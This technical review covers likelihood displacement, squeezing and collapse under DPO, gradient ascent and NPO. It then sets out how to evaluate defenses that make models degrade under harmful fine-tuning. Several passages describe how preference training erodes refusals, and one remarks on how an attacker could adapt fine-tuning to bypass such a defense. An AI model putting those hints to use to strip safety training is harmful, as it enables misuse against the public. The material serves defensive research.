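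Earlier explanations for displacement were limited model capacity, multiple training examples or long answers. Razin and colleagues saw displacement even when training on one prompt with one-word answers, so none of these is a necessary cause. They also saw it without the initial SFT round, and with IPO, a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed gap between the two answers.

### Similar answers fall together

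For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of which training pairs cause displacement. At each position in an answer, the network holds a list of numbers, the hidden embedding, which summarises the text so far and from which it computes the next token. Let $H^+$ be the sum of these embeddings over the preferred answer and $H^-$ the sum over the rejected one. The centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score, is

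$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle H^+,H^-\rangle-\|H^+\|^2$$

The first term is large when the two sums point in the same direction, and the second subtracts the squared length of the preferred answer's sum. A high score means that the network represents the answers similarly, so lowering the probability of one also lowers the probability of the other. The derivation makes the simplifying assumption that training can set each hidden embedding freely.

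The score nevertheless predicted displacement well. Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, by CHES score and trained models on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. The higher a group's score, the more the probability of its preferred answers fell, and in the lowest-scoring groups it rose. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other barely predicted displacement. Some of the score's predictive power may come from length, because the rejected answer in high-scoring pairs was often longer than the preferred one.

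*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that several research teams have blamed pairs of similar answers for the fall in the preferred answer's probability, though they measured similarity in different ways. The low-scoring groups also show that DPO does not always lower that probability.

### Refusal training that removed refusals

In the experiment most relevant to harmful fine-tuning, Razin and colleagues tried to make two chat models safer, though both already refused most unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers to every unsafe prompt in the SORRY-Bench benchmark, and a separate model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. The researchers ranked refusals above other answers, used a reward model to break ties, and trained with DPO on 85% of the prompts. The refusal rate on those prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4%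 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with similar drops on the held-out prompts.

The refusal rate fell because of the answer pairs used in training. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so training lowered the probability of one refusal to favour another. The network represents refusals similarly, and the preferred refusals also became less likely. Training only on pairs of two refusals was enough to lower the refusal rate, and so was training only on pairs with no refusals.

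This bears on the SDD paper's prediction that the model will produce nonsense, because here DPO directly lowered the probability of refusals, and many of them disappeared. Razin and colleagues give examples of prompts for which the model wrote two refusals before training and complied afterward. The examples don't show how often this happens, and a refusal rate can't distinguish a useful harmful answer from gibberish. But they show that probability taken from refusals can move directly to compliant answers, even when training doesn't target one. Both models date from 2024 and are small by current standards.

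Razin and colleagues prevented the drop by keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, which raised the refusal rate instead. Adding an SFT term for the preferred answer also prevented the drop but raised refusals less. Training on SORRY-Bench's own human-labelled answers, which came from a varied set of models, caused no displacement.

### The squeezing effect

Some answers become less likely along with the rejected one because they are similar to it. Ren and Sutherland describe another mechanism, the squeezing effect, which comes from softmax. When training pushes down an answer that is already unlikely, the model's most likely answer gains probability, and most of the others can lose it.

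Training pushes an answer $y$ down by reversing the SFT step. A reversed step of size 3 lowers the logit of $y$ by $3(1-p_y)$ and raises the logit of every other answer $i$ by $3p_i$, so likely answers get a much bigger boost than unlikely ones. For example, if answers A, B, C and D have probabilities 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, pushing down D raises the logits of A, B and C by 2.1, 0.6 and 0.27.

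| Answer | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.37 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.47 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

D had a probability of only 0.01, so almost all of A's 0.22 gain came from B and C, which the training step did not target. If the same step instead pushes down A, the model's most likely answer, the other three all gain probability and the distribution becomes flatter.

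Ren and Sutherland prove that, in a simple one-step classifier, the answer being pushed down always loses probability and the most likely of the other answers always gains it. The remaining answers only tend to lose probability, and this tendency is stronger when the model is more confident and when the rejected answer is less likely. In their simulation of a classifier with 50 options, pushing down the most likely option moved probability to the other likely ones. Pushing down an option with a probability of about 0.00001 raised the most likely option and lowered all the rest, including the other likely ones.

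The DPO steps in the three-outcome table showed no squeezing because the upward and downward pushes acted on the same distribution and their side effects cancelled. They cancel only while the two answers share the same preceding text. After the answers diverge, the rejected answer's later tokens come from separate distributions, where there is no upward push to cancel the side effects of the downward one.

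An undefended model's most likely answers to harmful prompts are refusals, so preference tuning against them starts out like pushing down A. Squeezing should be weak at first, but it could grow if training continued long after refusals had become rare, because DPO keeps pushing them down. At $\beta=0.1$, a common setting, the push still has about 38% of its initial strength after the log-probability gap between the two answers has widened by 14.45. Plain SFT doesn't directly push any answer down, so harmful fine-tuning by SFT doesn't cause this kind of squeezing.

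### Measured shifts during training

Ren and Sutherland tested their account on Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion weights. They trained the models on 5,000 examples. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the log-probability of many kinds of answers, including rephrasings of both answers in each pair, answers to other questions, and random words.

Under SFT, the probability of the target answer rose throughout. Similar answers, including the less preferred answer to the same question, became slightly more likely at first and then less likely. Random word strings became less likely from the start, at least on ordinary prompts.

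DPO lowered the probability of every kind of answer that Ren and Sutherland tracked, including the preferred ones. To find where the probability went, they recorded the probability of the model's top-ranked token at each position in the preferred answer. In the run they show, the summed log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. The model was putting much more probability on its top-ranked continuations, whether or not they were good. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this makes repeated phrases more likely, and *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) also lists repetition as a consequence of squeezing. Of the effects these mechanisms produce, repetition is the closest to the nonsense that the SDD paper predicts, but it arises mainly when the rejected answers were already unlikely.

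More recent measurements show that the size of the effect varies. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, trained Pythia-410M with DPO on Anthropic's dataset of human preferences. The log-probability of the preferred answers fell by 11.90 and that of the rejected ones by 26.35, while that of the top tokens rose by 5.85. A fall of 11.90 makes an entire answer about 150,000 times less likely, but if spread evenly over 100 tokens, it lowers the probability of each by only about 11%.

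On the same data, the preferred answers fell by 6.24 in Qwen1.5-7B and by only 0.06 in LLaMA-7B. On UltraFeedback, they rose by 1.13 in LLaMA-7B. The two models are the same size, so neither the DPO loss nor a model's size is enough to predict how far the preferred answer will fall.

### Why the rejected answer can dominate

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking DPO* that DPO's loss approaches its minimum as the rejected answer's probability goes to zero, almost regardless of the preferred answer's probability. This is because the loss depends on log-probabilities, which can fall without limit but can't rise above zero. Raising a preferred answer's probability from 0.40 to 1 adds only 0.92 to its log-probability, while lowering a rejected answer's probability from 0.10 to 0.001 subtracts 4.6.

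Cho and colleagues also argue from the gradient. The loss changes with the rejected answer's probability at a rate proportional to $1/\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$, which grows without limit as that probability nears zero. This argument is weaker than it looks because training acts on the weights and so on the logits, and softmax makes a small probability correspondingly hard to change, which cancels the growth. In the logit formula above, the pushes on the two answers are equally strong, and the rejected answer dominates because its log-probability can fall without limit.

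They trained a Qwen model with half a billion weights for 100 passes over 1% of UltraFeedback. As expected, the log-probabilities of both answers fell under DPO, with the rejected answer's falling faster, and their combined probability fell too. The probability they lost must have gone to answers outside the pair. Training for so many passes on so little data makes the effect easy to see, but the result is a weaker guide to the effect's size in ordinary training.

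Studies of models that handle both images and text describe a similar effect. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) traces squeezing to rejected answers that the model already separates easily from the preferred ones, because DPO's weakening factor doesn't reduce their influence on training enough. In *ACPO* (2026), the preferred answer's log-probability relative to the reference model rises briefly under DPO and then falls markedly after step 1,000, so short and long runs can give opposite results.

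### Remedies and how well they work

Most remedies either keep the preferred answer's probability up or limit how hard training pushes down the rejected one. A simple way to do the first is to add an SFT term to the DPO loss. Cho and colleagues warn that at common settings this term is at least ten times as strong as DPO's own upward push, so the model can drift far from its starting point. DPO-Positive adds a penalty whenever the preferred answer falls below its original probability.

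Their own method, Bounded-DPO, limits the other side. In the loss, it replaces the rejected answer's current probability with a mixture of its current and original probabilities:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{mix}}(y_l\mid x)=\lambda\,\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)+(1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)$$

The mixing weight $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. Even if the rejected answer's current probability reaches zero, the mixture stays at $(1-\lambda)$ times the original value, so pushing the answer down further gains little. Cho and colleagues prove that the preferred answer then keeps at least $(1-\lambda)$ of its original probability, or half at their recommended setting of 0.5. The proof covers a single training pair and assumes that every step lowers the loss.

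Ren and Sutherland instead run SFT on both answers before DPO, including the one that DPO will reject, so that DPO pushes down a likely answer rather than an unlikely one. This weakened the squeezing in a Qwen1.5 model with 1.8 billion weights. After four passes of DPO, the model's answers won 69% of comparisons against those of the standard method with GPT-3.5 as the judge, and 60% with Claude 3 Haiku.

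Mouiche and Bahi compared this "extended SFT" with several other methods on Pythia-410M. DPO-Shift weakens the push on all rejected answers by the same factor. IPO trains toward a limited gap between preferred and rejected answers, and Cal-DPO ties the log-probability changes to a fixed target. Their own method, Gate-DPO, weakens the push on a rejected answer only once that answer has become unlikely. The table shows changes in log-probability. Its Gate-DPO results are for the version that evaluates each answer as a whole.

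| Method | Gap between the pair | Preferred answers | Unrelated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| Extended SFT, then DPO | +8.86 | −12.20 | −20.27 |
| DPO-Shift | +14.81 | −10.60 | −25.07 |
| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gate-DPO | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |

The methods that limit the gap, or stop pushing an answer down once it is rare, removed most of the damage. Extended SFT did not protect the preferred answers here, which casts some doubt on how far Ren and Sutherland's result extends beyond their own setup. The "unrelated answers" are unrelated replies to the same kind of prompt, so the drop in their probability does not measure general competence. Mouiche and Bahi tested output quality on only 30 prompts, where AI judges preferred the gated versions in 52% to 69% of comparisons.

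Researchers still disagree about the root cause. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes it to DPO not accounting for answers outside the pair, and adds a term that keeps the pair's total probability constant. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) explores a different way to penalise drift from the reference model. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues against discarding difficult pairs. Its method trains on them differently, and on Llama-3-8B it beat both DPO-Positive and the added SFT term.

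An attacker who found that preference tuning was shifting probability to useless text could also limit how strongly training pushes down the refusals, or switch to SFT.

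## When pushing answers down harms unrelated abilities

Pushing down some of a model's answers can destroy unrelated abilities, but it can also improve the model. Researchers have seen both outcomes in training that wasn't about removing safety. The worst damage came from a loss that never stops pushing those answers down.

### How a push reaches other prompts

Training a model on one prompt also changes its answers to other prompts, because the model uses the same weights for all of them. In Ren and Sutherland's formula, the factor $K$ sets the size of this change. In a very simple model, $K$ is the overlap between the model's representations of the trained prompt and the other prompt.

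In a two-number model like the earlier one for "No", "Never" and "Yes", suppose training pushes down the word "is" on the prompt (1, 3) by adjusting the word's numbers instead of the prompt's. A full-strength step of size 0.1 subtracts 0.1 and 0.3 from the word's two numbers. The word's logit falls by 1.0 on the trained prompt, by 0.7 on a similar prompt at (1, 2), and by only 0.1 on a barely related prompt at (1, 0).

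A single step has almost no effect on the barely related prompt. A hundred steps lower the logit of "is" there by 10, which makes it about 22,000 times less likely relative to a word whose logit hasn't changed. If good answers to that prompt need the word "is", the model can no longer write them. The damage therefore depends on both the overlap and the total push, and even a small overlap causes damage if the push continues long enough.

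### Gradient ascent and collapse

Unlearning is training that tries to remove the influence of particular data from a model, such as private details or copyrighted text. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses the sign of the SFT loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GA}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_F}\left[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

$D_F$ is the forget set, the prompts and answers that the model should unlearn. The loss has no minimum, because a log-probability can decrease without limit. The push on an answer also gets stronger as the answer's probability $p$ falls toward zero, because it is proportional to $1-p$ by the logit formula for SFT with its sign reversed.

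In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested this on TOFU, a benchmark with 200 invented authors and 20 questions about each. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on all the authors, then tried to make it forget some of them. When they used gradient ascent to remove 5% of the authors, the model's utility, a score for general abilities and real-world knowledge, quickly dropped to zero and its answers became gibberish. Even when they removed only two authors, forgetting was best at the sixth training step and then got drastically worse.

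Pushing answers down can clearly cause the collapse that the SDD paper predicts for harmful fine-tuning. But gradient ascent is an extreme case because it has no target answer to raise and no stopping point.

### A push that fades

To fix this, Zhang and colleagues took the DPO loss and dropped the preferred answer. The result is Negative Preference Optimization (NPO):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NPO}}(\theta)=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_F}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

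This loss can't fall below zero. Its gradient is that of gradient ascent, with each example multiplied by a weight:

$$W=\frac{2\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^{\beta}+\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\beta}}$$

The weight on NPO's gradient starts at 1 and shrinks as the answer becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. With $\beta=0.1$, the weight is 0.24 after the answer's log-probability falls by 20, and 0.013 after it falls by 50. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the weight stays close to 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

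The table uses the two-number model to show how this affects other prompts. It gives the approximate fall in the logit of "is" if every step has full strength under gradient ascent and strength $W$ under NPO, with $\beta=0.1$. For simplicity, it assumes that the log-probability falls by the same amount as the logit.

| Steps | Gradient ascent: trained prompt | Gradient ascent: barely related prompt | NPO: trained prompt | NPO: barely related prompt |
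|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 8 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 29 | 2.9 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 53 | 5.3 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 76 | 7.6 |

Taking ten times as many steps does ten times the damage under gradient ascent, but under NPO it adds only about 23 to the fall on the trained prompt, because the push weakens almost as fast as the number of steps grows. Zhang and colleagues prove the same pattern for a logistic model, a simple two-answer classifier. Its weights move away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO. The proof assumes that the examples to be forgotten barely overlap, and it doesn't cover language models.

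On TOFU, NPO did far better when combined with a retain loss, which is ordinary SFT on the data the model should keep. This combination was the only method that passed the researchers' test of successful forgetting for 10% of TOFU's authors while preserving most of the model's utility. With a heavier retain loss, it passed even for 50% and 90% of the authors, with utility above 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1.

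*RIFT* (2026) also attributes forgetting to the loss having no minimum. Its additional argument about exploding gradients has the same weakness as Cho and colleagues' argument. A push of constant strength that never stops is enough to explain the collapse.

### Preference tuning that damaged reasoning

DPO's push fades like NPO's, but it has still hurt models. An early response was DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024. As Cho and colleagues present it, the method subtracts its penalty for a less likely preferred answer inside DPO's $\sigma$ function:

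$$\lambda\,\beta\,\max\!\left(0,\;\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}\right)$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. Cho and colleagues object that training can still lower the loss by making the rejected answer much less likely. With $\lambda=5$, for example, a model that halves the preferred answer's probability only has to cut the rejected answer's probability to 1/64 of its previous value to keep the same loss.

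The damage varies widely in later measurements. *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) reports that DPO on whole solutions cut Qwen2-7B-SFT's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, from 88.3% to 27.3%. For three other starting models, the change ranged from a loss of 16.2 points to a gain of 0.9. Step-DPO, a variant that compares single reasoning steps, raised Qwen2-7B-SFT's score by 0.1 points. In *Hard Negative Sample-Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models* (2025), DPO on randomly chosen pairs lowered small models' scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, by about one point and slightly raised their GSM8K scores.

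One explanation is that right and wrong solutions share much of their text. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) argues that heavily penalising a wrong solution also penalises the correct steps inside it. *ChainPrune* (2026) likewise links a decline in reasoning to the two answers' probabilities tending to rise and fall together. When two answers had the same reasoning and differed only in format, the Ling developers applied the DPO loss only to the formatting, so that training wouldn't penalise valid reasoning (*Every FLOP Counts*, 2025).

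All of these studies trained and tested models on maths. They show that pushing down bad answers can damage good answers to similar questions, but they provide little evidence about unrelated abilities. The explanation still gives some support to the idea that losing varied prose harms a model more than losing stock refusals. A long text about coffee shares more words and phrases with ordinary good answers than a stock refusal does, so an attack that pushed it down directly might do more damage.

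### Penalising only the model's own mistakes

In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own answers, and training makes each one more or less likely according to its score. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B write eight solutions to each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH, checked the final answers automatically, and trained the model only to make the wrong solutions less likely. They also tested the opposite method, which rewards correct solutions and ignores wrong ones, and GRPO, a standard method that uses both.

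The table shows the percentage of problems solved in one attempt and in at least one of 256 attempts. AIME 2025 and AMC23 are competition problem sets.

| Training | MATH: 1 / 256 | AIME 2025: 1 / 256 | AMC23: 1 / 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 / 96.9 | 6.1 / 46.7 | 41.0 / 100.0 |
| Wrong solutions only | 75.7 / 96.9 | 10.0 / 53.3 | 60.9 / 100.0 |
| Correct solutions only | 74.1 / 91.2 | 11.6 / 43.3 | 62.6 / 92.5 |
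| GRPO (both) | 76.3 / 95.5 | 10.3 / 50.0 | 61.7 / 97.5 |

Training that only pushed down wrong answers made the model much better at solving problems in one attempt, without making it worse when it had 256 attempts. Rewarding correct solutions did make it worse at 256 attempts, because its answers became less varied. In a second model, Qwen3-4B, penalising wrong solutions raised the one-attempt score on MATH to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% it reaches when it reasons at length before answering.

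The size of the push on each token helps explain why this model didn't collapse. Zhu and colleagues derive that the average push on a token with probability $p$ is proportional to $p(1-p)$, compared with $1-p$ for gradient ascent. The extra factor of $p$ arises because the model trains only on what it writes, so once it stops making a mistake, that mistake no longer appears in the training data and the push ends. A token with a probability of 0.001 gets almost the full push under gradient ascent, but only about a thousandth of it here. A token that the model is nearly sure of, such as a routine piece of grammar, also gets a tiny push. In addition, their training loss stops lowering a token's probability once it has fallen 20% since the model wrote the solution.

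Despite these protections, Zhu and colleagues report that performance declines noticeably after hundreds of training steps on wrong solutions alone. *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026) reports a more severe failure. Of two runs with identical settings that gave extra weight to wrong answers, one stayed fairly stable and the other collapsed after about step 78. Some of this instability may have a technical cause. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) finds that training on wrong answers widens the gap between the token probabilities computed by the training software and those computed by the text-generating software.

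*A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* (2026) also finds that training on wrong answers alone works quickly at first and then collapses, for two distinct reasons. Pushing down likely tokens spreads probability over many alternatives, making the text increasingly random. Pushing down unlikely tokens can help early on but may end in overconfidence, which fits the squeezing effect. The first cause matters more for the SDD paper's claim, because refusals are very likely answers. However, harmful fine-tuning has a target answer to absorb the probability, which these runs lacked.

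None of this evidence shows what happens to unrelated abilities. Zhu and colleagues tested only maths, so their model could have become worse at history or translation without anyone noticing.

### How far the model moves

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, did test unrelated abilities. They propose that forgetting depends on how far training moves the model's answers on the new task, whatever method moves them. Their measure is

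$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\tau}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\right)\right]$$

Here $\tau$ is the new task, $\pi_0$ is the model before training and $\pi$ is the model afterwards. By the identity given earlier, this divergence is the average drop in the log-probability of the original responses on the trained prompts. The SDD paper blames that drop for lost competence. But the divergence grows in the same way whether training pushes the old answers down or pulls new ones up.

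Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on maths, science questions or tool use, using dozens of settings, and tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. A curve based on the divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting. In a small image network, which they could train to completion, it accounted for 96%, while measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for at most 58%. They also worked out which training labels would solve the image task with the smallest divergence. SFT on those labels caused the least forgetting of all, which is good evidence, at least in the small network, that divergence causes forgetting.

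To find out whether pushing answers down matters in itself, they compared four methods on the science questions.

| Method | Source of answers | Pushes down wrong answers | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | The model itself | Yes | Low |
| 1–0 Reinforce | The model itself | No | Low |
| SFT | Outside | No | High |
| SimPO (a relative of DPO) | Outside | Yes | High |

Forgetting depended on where the training answers came from, and pushing wrong answers down made little difference. A model that learns from its own answers only shifts probability among things it already tends to write, whereas outside answers can change it much more. The comparison covers only one task and one small model. It also leaves out the most damaging way to push answers down, because Shenfeld and colleagues chose SimPO after simply lowering the log-probability of wrong answers proved too unstable to train.

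If this account is right, harmful fine-tuning should cause some forgetting, because it trains the model on outside answers that it would almost never write itself. If refusals fall from 97% to 1% of a model's answers on the trained prompts, the divergence on those prompts must be at least 4.3, whatever replaces the refusals. But nobody can convert this number into lost benchmark points, because the curve relating divergence to forgetting comes from other tasks.

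Later studies also find that training on a model's own answers reduces forgetting, but that divergence predicts forgetting less reliably. In *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025), Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion weights forgot less under reinforcement learning than under SFT for this reason. The correlation between divergence and forgetting was only 0.52, though, and more divergence didn't always mean more forgetting.

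In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) taught models new facts from documents. The correlation was moderate for one set of documents and often negative for the other, but each comparison had only six data points. Adding a divergence penalty to ordinary fine-tuning also did little to prevent losses in maths, coding and instruction-following.

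The same study shows that a model can lose a lot of ability even when no loss term pushes any answer down. Ordinary fine-tuning on documents lowered Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct's scores by more than 25 points in maths and nearly 15 in following instructions. Across benchmarks, the skills that had improved most in the model's later training also declined most, with a correlation of about 0.9. Skills that the model already had from its initial training on raw text barely changed. This looks like a partial return to an earlier, still coherent stage of the model.

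### Conditions for serious damage

These results suggest that the loss function matters most to whether pushing answers down harms unrelated abilities. Of these methods, only gradient ascent reliably made a model produce gibberish. Under SFT and DPO, the usual choices for harmful fine-tuning, the downward push on safe answers fades. An attacker would have to choose an unbounded loss to cause the same collapse, and has no obvious reason to do so.

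Duration also matters, because the effect of pushing answers down accumulates even as the push weakens. Training on wrong solutions did harm after hundreds of steps. Attacks that succeed within a few updates end much sooner, although their steps may be larger.

The damage can spread less when other prompts differ from the ones used in training. Zhang and colleagues tested this with artificial data. When the prompts to forget and the prompts to keep came from the same distribution, a method's error was the same on both groups, so it couldn't change one without changing the other. A safety-trained model is better protected because it must represent harmful and harmless requests differently to refuse one and answer the other. But the separation is imperfect. When the researchers used DPO to replace facts about invented authors with "I don't know", the model also began to give that answer to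 common-sense questions. The preferred answer spread to other prompts in this case, and in harmful fine-tuning the preferred answer is compliance.

Finally, raising the probability of good answers during the same training helps protect the model's other abilities. In the TOFU experiments, a heavier retain loss steadily increased utility, but gradient ascent's forgetting still broke down after an early peak. When answers were pushed down more gently, a small weight on good ones was enough. Zhu and colleagues gave correct solutions a tenth of the weight of wrong ones, and the decline from long training disappeared. Harmful fine-tuning usually has similar protection built in, because its target answers are fluent and coherent text.

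## How to measure lost competence after harmful fine-tuning

A model can score worse after harmful fine-tuning for reasons other than the pushing down of its own safe answers. The defence may have weakened it before the attack, or it may have forgotten some of what it knew, as can happen with any further training. It may also still know the answers but no longer write them in the form the test requires. An evaluator can tell these cases apart, but needs more than one score from before the attack and one from after.

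### Six scores to compare

The evaluator runs the same tests on an undefended and a defended copy of the same model before further training, after harmless fine-tuning and after harmful fine-tuning. The table shows which of these six scores Chen and colleagues report, as per cent correct, for Llama-2-7b-chat on MMLU, a knowledge test with four options per question.

| | Before | After harmless fine-tuning | After harmful fine-tuning |
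|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 46.35 | not reported | not reported |
| Self-Degraded Defense | 47.04 | 49.14 | 29.33 |

The defended model lost 17.7 points under harmful fine-tuning. The undefended model's score after the same attack is missing, so we can't tell how much of this loss the defence caused. If the undefended model also fell to about 29, the defence added nothing to the loss, but if it stayed near 46, the defence caused nearly all of it. The undefended model's score after harmless fine-tuning is also missing, so we don't know how much competence it loses through ordinary forgetting.

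The remaining scores matter as well:

- Without the undefended model's starting score, the cost of the defence itself stays hidden. This cost can be large. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TAMPERBENCH*, tested a published Llama-3-8B-Instruct model protected by TAR, a defence that simulates attacks during safety training. Before any attack, it scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, a harder test with up to ten options per question. The undefended model scored about 45%.
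- Without the defended model's starting score, the evaluator could mistake that cost for damage from the attack.
- Without the defended model's score after harmless fine-tuning, the evaluator can't tell whether the model breaks only under attack or under any further training, which would also hurt honest users.

With all six scores, we can compare how far each model's score after harmful fine-tuning falls below its score after harmless fine-tuning. In the table, this gap is 19.8 points for the defended model. If the undefended model had scored 48 after harmless fine-tuning and 44 after harmful fine-tuning, its gap would be 4 points, and the defence would account for the other 15.8.

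This comparison works only if the harmful and harmless training differ in little except harmfulness. Chen and colleagues used chatbot conversations as harmless data and a collection of harmful requests as harmful data, so differences in style or length could explain part of the gap. Hossain and colleagues matched the two more closely, with 1,350 examples and the same range of training settings tried for each, but their harmless examples were passages from books rather than answers to questions.

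A control run can change the explanation for a loss of competence. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's MMLU-Pro score fell from about 40% to 8% after training with CTRL, a defence that rewrites training data. Hossain and colleagues then trained the model on the same mix of data without the rewriting, and it did just as badly, so the drop came from the data or the training settings, not the rewriting.

### Which abilities to test

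One benchmark can miss a loss that another would reveal. The Qwen model that Padmanabhan and colleagues trained on documents, for example, lost more in maths than in following instructions. The tests should cover at least these abilities:

| Ability | Example | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | MMLU-Pro, 14 subjects | Share of correct options |
| Instruction following | IFEval, 541 prompts | A program checks whether the answer obeys the instructions |
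| Reasoning | Minerva-Math | Share of correct final answers |
| Free answers | MT-Bench, conversations | GPT-4 rates each answer on a 10-point scale |

Hossain and colleagues used only MMLU-Pro in their main experiments, and checked this choice on 48 combinations of model and attack. MMLU-Pro scores fell by at least 10% of their earlier value in 28 of them. Scores on the other three tests in the table, and on a coding test, also fell by at least 10% in 79% to 89% of those 28 cases. Scores on LAB-Bench, a test of biology research skills, showed no relation to MMLU-Pro scores.

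So a large drop in MMLU-Pro usually means a broad loss of competence, but these percentages don't measure how often a model keeps its MMLU-Pro score and loses something else. A model could do well on multiple-choice questions and still write poor free-form answers, and the quality of its writing matters more to someone who wants a convincing scam message.

### Correcting for chance

A model with no relevant ability still scores at chance level, which is about 10% on MMLU-Pro. If $s_0$ is the score before training, $s_1$ the score afterwards and $c$ the chance level, the share of above-chance ability that the model has lost is

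$$\text{loss}=\frac{s_0-s_1}{s_0-c}$$

Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an undefended model, on harmful data many times and picked the run with the highest harmfulness score, ignoring competence. In that run, the model's MMLU-Pro score fell from 59% to 18%, a loss of 41 points, or 69% of the original score. Random guessing would score 10%, so the model lost 41 of its 49 points above chance, or 84%.

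The correction also makes the Self-Degraded Defense result look stronger. Chen and colleagues describe the fall to 29.33 as a 36% decline from the undefended model's score, but the loss is 80% when measured from the defended model's starting score and corrected for chance. *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models* (2024) also accounts for chance on two-option questions by measuring how far a model's accuracy remains above 50%.

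Random guessing wouldn't produce a score far below chance, so such a score needs a different explanation. On OpenBookQA, another four-option test, the defended Llama-2-7b-chat fell from 33.0% to 13.8%, where guessing would score about 25%. Something must have steered the model away from the right options, perhaps a bias in how the test compares answers of different lengths. The drop is therefore evidence that the model changed, but it doesn't measure how much knowledge the model lost.

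An average score can also hide losses when gains on other questions cancel them out. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) therefore counts the questions that a model answered correctly before training and wrongly afterwards, and separately counts those that changed from wrong to right. Some of these changes happen by chance. If a model guesses on a four-option question both times, it goes from right to wrong with probability $\frac14\times\frac34$, or about 19%. The method subtracts an estimate of these chance changes, assuming that the two guesses are independent and that every option is equally likely. Independence is doubtful because two versions of the same model probably share many biases.

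### Lost ability or lost format

Benchmark software often searches the model's output for a letter such as "C". A model that writes out the correct option without its letter gets no credit, so its score understates its competence.

Hossain and colleagues checked whether answer format explained the low score of the TAR model that got 18%. It gave no letter in 22% of its answers, while the undefended model always gave one. When a language model graded the answers instead, with the question and all the options in view, the score rose only to 24%, still far below the 40% or more of the other published defended models they tested. Format explained a small part of the gap, and most of it was lost ability. For the other models and attacks, the two ways of grading gave the same result 98.4% of the time, so the simpler letter search was usually good enough.

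Reading the answers can reveal other faults. MMLU-Pro prompts usually start with a few solved examples, and the CTRL model kept repeating the answer to one of them. The examples alone might have caused this, so Hossain and colleagues removed them. The score was still 8%, and the model gave wrong answers or kept repeating the word "assistant", so the meaningless output was not just an effect of the examples.

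### The utility constraint and its noise

For most combinations of model and attack, Hossain and colleagues make 40 training runs with different settings and measure harmfulness and MMLU-Pro after each. As a utility constraint, they discard every run that lowers MMLU-Pro by more than 10% of its original value, then report the most harmful run that remains. Without this rule, they would have reported the broken Qwen3-8B as the result for its attack, although less damaging runs also produced very harmful models.

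The limit is relative, so a model that starts at 45% may lose 4.5 points. But Hossain and colleagues test on only 560 questions to save computing time. For a score $s$ on $n$ questions, the 95% margin of error is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}$$

For a score of 45%, the margin of error is 4.1 points, almost as large as the permitted drop. The margin rises to about 5.8 points for the difference between two scores from separate sets of questions. With that margin, a run that lowered the model's true score by 7 points would pass the test about one time in five. Choosing among 40 runs adds a bias, because runs that scored well on MMLU-Pro by chance are more likely to pass. The evaluator should therefore retest the chosen run on new questions.

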